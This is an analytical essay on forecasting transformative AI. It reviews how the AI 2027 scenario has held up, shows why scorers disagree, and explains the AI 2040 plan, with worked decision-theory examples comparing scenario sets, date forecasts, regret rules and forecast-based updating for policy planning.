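China has not merged its AI projects, as it does in the story. This matters more to the plot than a missed benchmark, because the merger strengthens the race that makes the American company reluctant to slow down. In August the AI Futures Project also conceded that AI companies' security was worse than in the story, and that its largest numerical error was in forecasting how much the public thinks about AI. It suspected it had picked a poor survey to measure this, since AI did seem to be a much bigger public issue than a year earlier.

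*AI 2027* has so far predicted the direction of events well but somewhat overestimated their speed. Most forecasters made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. But the most important predictions in *AI 2027*, about automated research and loss of control, are for 2027 and later, so its record so far is little evidence of whether they will prove accurate.

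### Why scorers disagree

Stories have no standard scoring rule, unlike probability forecasts such as "30% by 2035", so each scorer decides which parts of a story count as claims and how closely events must match them.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. It reported that 51% were confirmed, ahead or on track. That share is 87% (27 of 31) without the emerging predictions and those not yet testable, and 32% (17 of 53) if only confirmed and ahead-of-schedule predictions count.

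Averages depend just as much on weighting. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions for 2025, seven of which concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75% of that predicted, but they preferred to average by category, which gave about 65%. A commentator at the blog Second Thoughts objected that even 65% was too generous, because it was based largely on benchmarks and data centres, while AI's speed-up of research was at only 17% of the predicted level. Yet by November the AI Futures Project put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the story. The two measures may not be identical, but the change shows how uncertain the grades are for the trend that drives the plot.

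Another problem is that real events may match a story only loosely. In *AI 2027*, the government has "AI safety sympathizers" fired or sidelined inside the leading company. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) saw a parallel in the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of its terms. In both cases, officials treated concern about safety as disloyalty. But the leading company in the story works closely with the government, so the dispute could equally count as a miss. FutureSearch, which had contributed forecasts to *AI 2027*, admitted that it couldn't measure how many of the details were right.

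Even a clear claim can become ambiguous. Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 story had AI adding nothing to GDP growth in 2026. Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026) attributed part of an upward revision in growth to investment in AI. Whether the claim was wrong depends on whether AI's contribution to growth includes building data centres or only the work that AI does in them.

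Some claims were also too easy to deserve much credit. *AI 2027* described how companies write down rules for their models' behaviour, which Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged was already true when they published it. Spicer therefore rated each claim's difficulty, and every claim that turned out wrong had been at least somewhat speculative. A fair comparison would need other people's stories from the same date, scored by the same rules, but few are detailed enough.

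### A plan dated 2040

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published a third story, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI companies make their research public, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. In the story, it would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

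The date in the title of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* reflects a policy choice inside the story. The project's page calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and the group expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. Readers who take the date as a forecast, as they did with *AI 2027*, would wrongly conclude that the group now expects such AI 13 years later than it did before.

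If the two countries never sign an agreement, that won't show that the plan was bad, just as a patient who refuses a treatment doesn't show that the treatment fails. The group does present what follows the agreement as a prediction, so the relevant probability is

P(the described effects | governments carry out the plan).

Critics can dispute that number now, or argue that governments could never carry out the plan. One reader of the announcement made the second argument. He doubted that politicians would see AI as inseparable from rivalry with China by 2028, and thought a government that did would probably take over the AI companies, which doesn't happen in the story.

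### Which uses survive the evidence

The AI Futures Project defends stories mainly by arguing that they expose weak plans. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which it works. For example, someone who wants to retrain office workers after AI takes their jobs has to say which jobs they would move to and how soon robots could do those too. Someone who wants America to win the race to AGI has to say what it would do with its lead.

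The group found a flaw in its own plan while drafting *AI 2040*. The writers wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop that technology, and this changed which policies they considered urgent. Lifland told AXRP that the team had also tried to write a good ending to *AI 2027* that would hold up even if making AI safe took more than a few months, but couldn't make the politics believable.

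The experiments don't undermine this use of stories, because it doesn't depend on how likely the story feels. A plan that needs a technology before anyone has invented it has a problem, however vivid the writing. But writing a story doesn't reliably reveal such problems. In 2021 Kokotajlo imagined AI assistants that would play video games with their users. He later told Collier that he should have done some rough arithmetic, because processing the images costs a lot and would bring in little extra revenue. The scene was easy to imagine, so writing it didn't prompt him to check.

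Kokotajlo also thinks that working through a story can show that a future is more plausible than it seemed. The experiments give much more reason to distrust this, because people's estimates can also rise even when they have learned nothing. The AI Futures Project calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing one. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) also warns that planners are more likely to anchor when they use a single scenario.

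A writer can guard against overrating a detailed story by recording a probability before starting and, if it rises, naming the step that changed. Discovering that a supposed obstacle is easy to overcome is a good reason to raise the estimate, but finding the whole sequence easier to imagine is not. For anyone who writes several stories, Tetlock's results suggest also checking that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes don't add up to more than 100%.

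Persuasion is the hardest use of scenarios to defend. Lifland said an advantage of scenarios is that they feel "more pressing or real" than abstract arguments, and he believed *AI 2027* had moved many readers in the right direction. Todd's finding that most people underestimated progress supports that belief. But a vivid scenario could have moved readers just as far if its forecast had been wrong, so their reaction is not evidence that the forecast was right.

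## When does a set of scenarios help a decision more than a date?

A planner needs only the parts of a forecast that could change the decision. A probability distribution over dates is enough if the results of every option depend only on when transformative AI arrives. But if two futures with the same arrival date require different actions, even a perfect date forecast leaves out information the planner needs.

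### A choice that depends only on the date

Suppose a research team must choose between two ways of testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour. A simple test would take three years to develop and be worth 1. A thorough one would take eight years and be worth 2. Either is worthless if transformative AI arrives before the team has finished, so the expected values are

simple: 1 × P(T > 3 years)
thorough: 2 × P(T > 8 years).

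The team can choose between the tests without scenarios, using only the chances of arrival within three years and within eight. If those chances are 20% and 50%, the simple test is worth 0.8 and the thorough one 1.0. If they are 50% and 80%, the values fall to 0.5 and 0.4, and the team should choose the simple test.

More generally, write u(a, w) for the payoff of action a in world w. A date forecast is enough if, for any two actions a and b, the difference u(a, w) − u(b, w) depends only on the arrival date in w. The payoffs themselves can vary for other reasons. For example, a recession might lower the value of both tests equally without changing which is better.

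The condition fails if the thorough test works only on AI built with today's methods. The team would then want the thorough test if scaling leads to transformative AI in ten years, but not if a new approach leads to it on the same date.

### One probability, two best choices

Suppose a ministry must decide whether to prepare for advanced AI by hiring specialists and strengthening its computer defences. Here are invented payoffs for three possible states of the world in 2035.

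| | Plateau | Costly capable AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Prepare | −2 | −2 | −9 |

Preparing costs the ministry 2, which it wastes if AI stalls. If AI is capable but expensive, hostile governments can still afford to use it for attacks, and an unprepared ministry loses 6. Transformative AI overwhelms the ministry whether or not it prepares, so preparing helps only a little.

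One forecaster gives the three futures probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. The expected payoffs are

wait: 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) + 0.3 × (−10) = −3.6
prepare: 0.6 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−9) = −4.1.

On the first forecast, the ministry should wait. Another forecaster gives probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. With these, waiting yields −6.6 and preparing still yields −4.1, so the ministry should prepare, even though both forecasters put the chance of transformative AI at 30%.

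With that 30% fixed, preparing is the better choice if the probability of costly capable AI is above about 18%. The ministry needs to know how the remaining probability is divided to make its decision, unless the chance of transformative AI is above two thirds.

Suppose the ministry could find out for certain whether transformative AI will arrive by 2035. If it believed the second forecaster, the answer would not improve its expected payoff, because it would prepare either way. If it believed the first, it would prepare after a yes and wait after a no, which would improve its expected payoff by 0.3. Finding out which of the three futures will happen would improve it by 0.7.

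### Choosing by regret

Some planners compare regrets instead of using probabilities. The regret of a choice in a scenario is how much less it yields than the best choice for that scenario would have.

| Regret | Plateau | Costly capable AI | Transformative AI | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Prepare | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Minimising the largest regret means preparing, whichever forecaster is right, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. That is useful when nobody trusts the probabilities, but it can also be wasteful. If a plateau were 99% likely and the other two futures shared the last 1%, the rule would still lead to preparing, even though preparing would have an expected payoff of about −2 and waiting about −0.1.

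The rule also depends heavily on which scenarios are in the set. If the scenario with capable but costly AI is removed, the largest regret is 1 for waiting and 2 for preparing, so the rule switches to waiting. The UK government's 2026 set has no scenario with capable but costly AI.

Adding a bad option can change which of the other options the rule selects. Suppose the ministry could also close its existing cyber-defence unit, which would yield 3 in a plateau and −12 in either of the other futures. The largest regret of closing the unit is 10, so the rule rejects it. But the new option raises the best result available in a plateau, which increases the largest regret of preparing to 5. The largest regret of waiting stays at 4, so the rule now selects waiting, although the results of waiting and preparing are the same as before.

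### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Climate researchers argued about this in 2001, after the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. Carbon emissions in 2100 were 30 billion tonnes in one of the main scenarios and 5.2 billion in another. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review by the US Climate Change Science Program, the developers refused to say how likely any scenario was. They called the six main scenarios "equally sound" but denied that this meant equally likely.

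The climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that to combat warming, the world had to assess how likely it was. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the argument on Schneider's side, which is that if experts don't provide probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably make up their own, without the techniques experts can use to control known biases.

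Many researchers who needed probabilities for carbon dioxide emission scenarios counted the scenarios or treated the whole range as equally likely. The climate experts surveyed in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) didn't give the scenarios equal chances. Counting also gives a future more weight just because someone wrote more versions of it. Someone who counted the UK's five AI scenarios this way would get a 40% chance of slow progress, since two of the five follow the slow trajectory.

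Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, answered Schneider two months later that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which is likeliest. Both had worked on the IPCC scenarios. There are several good arguments on their side:

- A detailed scenario has no clear boundary, so people may not know which real futures its probability covers. The LEAP survey asked for forecasts of votes because of this problem.
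- People may mistake a rough judgement for a measured fact once it has a number attached.
- Policymakers tend to trust the probabilities that suit their existing values and priorities.
- A published probability can influence the outcome.

*Global-Change Scenarios* found the last argument weak for global emissions, because a forecast would have to greatly change the behaviour of users who control much of the world's emissions. The argument is stronger for AI, where a few companies do most of the leading work. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent. They compare this to Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target the industry planned around.

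The American review concluded that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario set mainly projects one number, and weakest for complex stories. So a forecaster should give probabilities for an arrival date, while someone writing a story like Slow Burn has more reason not to. But the review also concluded that likelihoods become more valuable when a set has many different users, because its developers can't discuss their assumptions with each of them. It suggested labels such as "more likely" where a precise number would be too hard to defend. Such labels would be enough for the ministry, since its two forecasters disagree about whether costly capable AI is likely.

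The usefulness of scenarios and dates also depends on who is deciding. A hospital can treat AI regulation as an outside event and assign it a probability, but a government deciding whether to regulate can't. If the government builds strict regulation into all its scenarios, finds that AI does little harm in them, and concludes that it doesn't need to regulate, it has contradicted itself. The AI Futures Project's date forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so they suit a government considering a slowdown better than they suit a hospital.

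### Looking for a choice that works in most futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method at RAND that relies much less on agreed probabilities. In their book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, they rejected "What will the future bring?" as an unanswerable question, according to Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006). Their method, robust decision making, starts from the available choices:

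1. A computer simulates each strategy in a large number of plausible futures.
2. Analysts look for a strategy that does well compared with the others in a wide range of those futures.
3. They find the futures where it does badly and work out what those have in common.
4. They look for cheap changes that would reduce the losses there.
5. They calculate how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify a different strategy.

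*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) proposed this approach for deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. The paper contrasts the approach with "predict-then-act", in which experts first settle the probabilities and then rank the policies. In one climate study it describes, the best near-term strategy for cutting emissions depended mainly on the chance of very large damage and the chance of a highly variable climate, so policymakers could stop arguing about most of the other uncertainties.

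Preparing does worse than waiting only in a plateau, so the ministry could look for a way to prepare that wastes less in that scenario, perhaps by hiring specialists who would also improve its ordinary computer systems. If that reduced the cost in a plateau from 2 to 1 and changed nothing else, the first forecaster's expected payoff from preparing would be −3.5, slightly better than −3.6 for waiting. Both forecasters would then recommend preparing, although they would still disagree about the future. If the ministry found no such option, the forecasters would only have to settle whether the chance of costly capable AI is above 18%.

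Timeline models could supply futures for this kind of analysis. A planner could sort the AI Futures Project's simulated runs by whether a particular policy would have worked, then look for what the failures have in common. However, the model would first need to include prices and adoption.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is subjective too. Analysts choose the models, the range of inputs and the strategies, and they can miss a weakness that appears only in a future they didn't simulate. They can also assign probabilities without noticing, by counting the futures in which a strategy works. If 90% of the simulated futures are plateaus, a strategy that works in 90% of them may work only in the plateaus. Lempert and colleagues think predict-then-act is probably better when scientists can define the problem well, or when there are few ways to hedge.

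The dispute continued in 2020, when *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* argued that governments can take the preparatory steps that different climate scenarios have in common, and change course later if emissions turn out higher or lower. This works best when changing course is easy. A government that has to decide now on a power station that takes ten years to build must also judge now which future is more likely.

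### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues apply similar ideas to AI in their 2026 review for RAND. They state that the language models GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the primary drafting, while people directed, checked and revised the work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make these models, yet the researchers recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is a reason to check the review's arguments carefully, though it doesn't make its advice wrong.

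The review starts from the premise that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, dangerous systems could come into use without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began in the 2020s will still have gained skilled staff and better ways to test AI. But acting early has downsides that are harder to see. Rules written too soon can favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the research projects that never began. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument that being late is worse can justify almost any amount of spending, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe.

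They therefore separate policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI, and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety rules, which assume that transformative AI will arrive early, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which assumes that it will arrive late.

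Their advice on timing differs by subject:

- **Security:** Act when an AI first shows a dangerous ability, even if nobody has released it.
- **Research, infrastructure and talent:** Invest continuously, whatever the forecasts.
- **Jobs:** Respond to effects that appear in the labour market, but set up the means of paying and retraining people years earlier.

The advice on security is convincing, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it is on sale. The advice on research is less neutral than it looks, because public investment in AI may bring transformative AI closer, and someone who wants a slowdown would reject it on every timeline. Sarma and colleagues also admit that many of these preparations would come too late if AGI arrives within a few years. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and a training programme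 that starts now would have produced few graduates by then.

### How close are the triggers?

A trigger is an observable result, chosen in advance, that prompts a change of plan. Sarma and colleagues give two examples that should make governments reconsider any plan based on a long timeline: AI that can complete multiweek software projects by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

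The first may be close. Two working weeks are 80 hours, and METR's time horizon was 12 hours in February. If it has doubled every four months since then, it would have reached about 68 hours by December, or about 120 if it has doubled every three months. But completing half of a set of tidy tasks is easier than running a real project. An engineer led GitHub's long Copilot rewrite throughout, so it wasn't autonomous. "Multiweek" could also refer to either how long the AI works or how long a person would need.

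The closest public figure for the second trigger is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But that estimate covers only one company and relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. It also counts work that Claude led under human supervision, which may not be what Sarma and colleagues mean by "substantially automated".

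The choice of measure makes a large difference. Sarma and colleagues list the share of code written by AI as one possible way to track automation. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) takes its figure from a securities filing. Anthropic is far past 50% on that measure, but on the other it was about halfway there in August.

The date when Claude's share rises from 26% to 50% depends on how we extrapolate from February and August. On a straight line, it would reach 50% in February 2027. On an S-shaped curve, where the odds grow by the same factor each month, it would pass 50% by late October 2026.

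More automation also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Sarma and colleagues note that companies may have to automate more research just to keep up their current pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate is more direct evidence on whether progress has sped up, although it is very uncertain.

Sarma and colleagues advise using such indicators to prompt a reassessment rather than as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. They observe that AI has already passed professional examinations and many hard benchmarks, but no single result has dramatically changed policy, partly because people disagreed about what each result meant. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is enough reason to reassess a plan from early 2026.

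Reaching either trigger would be evidence against a plateau, which is the main thing the ministry needs to know about. But neither trigger concerns the price of AI. An employment agency would need one based on cost to judge whether AI will be cheap enough to replace many workers.

### Using forecasts to choose between scenarios

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed using forecasts and scenarios together, because they think scenario sets often cover too wide a range to guide a choice and individual forecasts cover too little. In a US intelligence tournament, Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. But for events three to five years away, even the best forecasters do little better than guessing.

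Scoblic and Tetlock suggested turning each long-term scenario into a cluster of short-term questions. For example, a RAND study of China in 2050 had four scenarios, called Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding. To test whether China was on the Triumphant path, they suggested asking whether it would control a disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international broadcaster would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. Each question has to be clear enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means, which rules out questions like "Will AI be affordable?"

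The ministry could ask whether, by the end of 2027, an AI will complete a specified multiweek project without help but at a higher cost than human engineers. Suppose it starts with the first forecaster's probabilities and judges how likely this sign, E, would be on the way to each future. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a scenario S:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E).

| Future in 2035 | Before | Chance of the sign | Product | After |
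|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 60% | 10% | 6% | 30% |
| Costly capable AI | 10% | 80% | 8% | 40% |
| Transformative AI | 30% | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% | 100% |

If the sign appears, waiting has an expected payoff of −5.4 and preparing −4.1, so the ministry should change its plan. The chance of transformative AI by 2035 is still 30%, so someone who followed only that number would see no reason to change it.

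The ministry can act before the sign appears. Suppose good forecasters raise their estimate of the chance of seeing it from 20% to 50%, and their reasons are evidence about the three futures only because they are evidence about the sign. The probability of costly capable AI then rises from 10% to about 21%, which is above the 18% at which preparing becomes the better choice. Scoblic and Tetlock consider this early warning the method's main advantage over traditional lists of warning signs, which are informative only after an event has happened.

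Some questions test a scenario much better than others. Growth above 10% in 2023 would have been remarkable even if China were on its way to dominance, so China's slower growth was hardly evidence against the Triumphant scenario. Overlapping questions can also mislead. If the ministry counted a second report of the same AI project as new evidence, it would raise the probability of costly capable AI from 40% to 78%. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore recommend varied questions, including some that could prove a scenario wrong.

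RAND and Metaculus have turned the idea into a five-step procedure, described in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* by Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman. Planners define the problem, write scenarios and break them down into observable signals, organise the resulting questions, feed the forecasts back into the scenarios, and brief policymakers before starting again. They choose questions by the value of the information the answers would provide. In the ministry's case, knowing whether the sign will appear improves the expected payoff from −3.6 to −3.34, provided there is still time to prepare afterwards. The question is therefore worth about 0.26, nearly as much as knowing for certain whether transformative AI will arrive by 2035.

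The estimates in the "chance of the sign" column are the weakest part of the method. Forecasters can build a track record of predicting whether the sign appears, but nobody can check how likely it would have been on the way to a future that didn't happen. If the ministry had put the chance of the sign on the way to a plateau at 40% instead of 10%, seeing it would have raised the probability of costly capable AI to only 21%.

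### Do these methods improve real decisions?

The evidence that some people forecast well is much stronger than the evidence that anyone makes better decisions as a result. The tournament results measure only accuracy. Scoblic and Tetlock give no example of their own combined method improving a government decision, and they report that critics of scenario planning see no consistent evidence for its supposed benefits. They write that intelligence agencies have occasionally used forecasting tournaments to inform their estimates, but call this only a first step.

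Governments may not use the good forecasts they have. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*, a proposal from a US foreign-policy think tank, cites a study of two government forecasting efforts that found the policy process had essentially ignored the forecasts. The proposal concludes that there isn't enough research or experience to know whether forecasting can become part of policymaking. Sarma and colleagues also think decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because giving an event a 20% chance doesn't show whether a particular action would change that chance.

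The usual evidence that scenarios help decisions is a success story, such as Shell's before the 1973 oil crisis, which doesn't show how many other companies wrote scenarios and gained nothing. The UK health department's use of the 2026 AI scenarios shows that officials will work with them, but not that they make better choices as a result.

Better evidence would be hard to collect because a good decision can turn out badly. If the ministry prepares on the second forecaster's advice and AI then stalls, it loses 2 even if the advice was sound. Researchers would have to compare many decisions to tell a good method from luck, and governments make few decisions about transformative AI. Researchers could instead randomly assign teams of officials to use dates, scenarios or both on smaller decisions whose results are known within a year or two, such as which software to buy or how many staff to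 train. That would show whether the methods help with ordinary planning, though not whether they help with a change as large as the industrial revolution.
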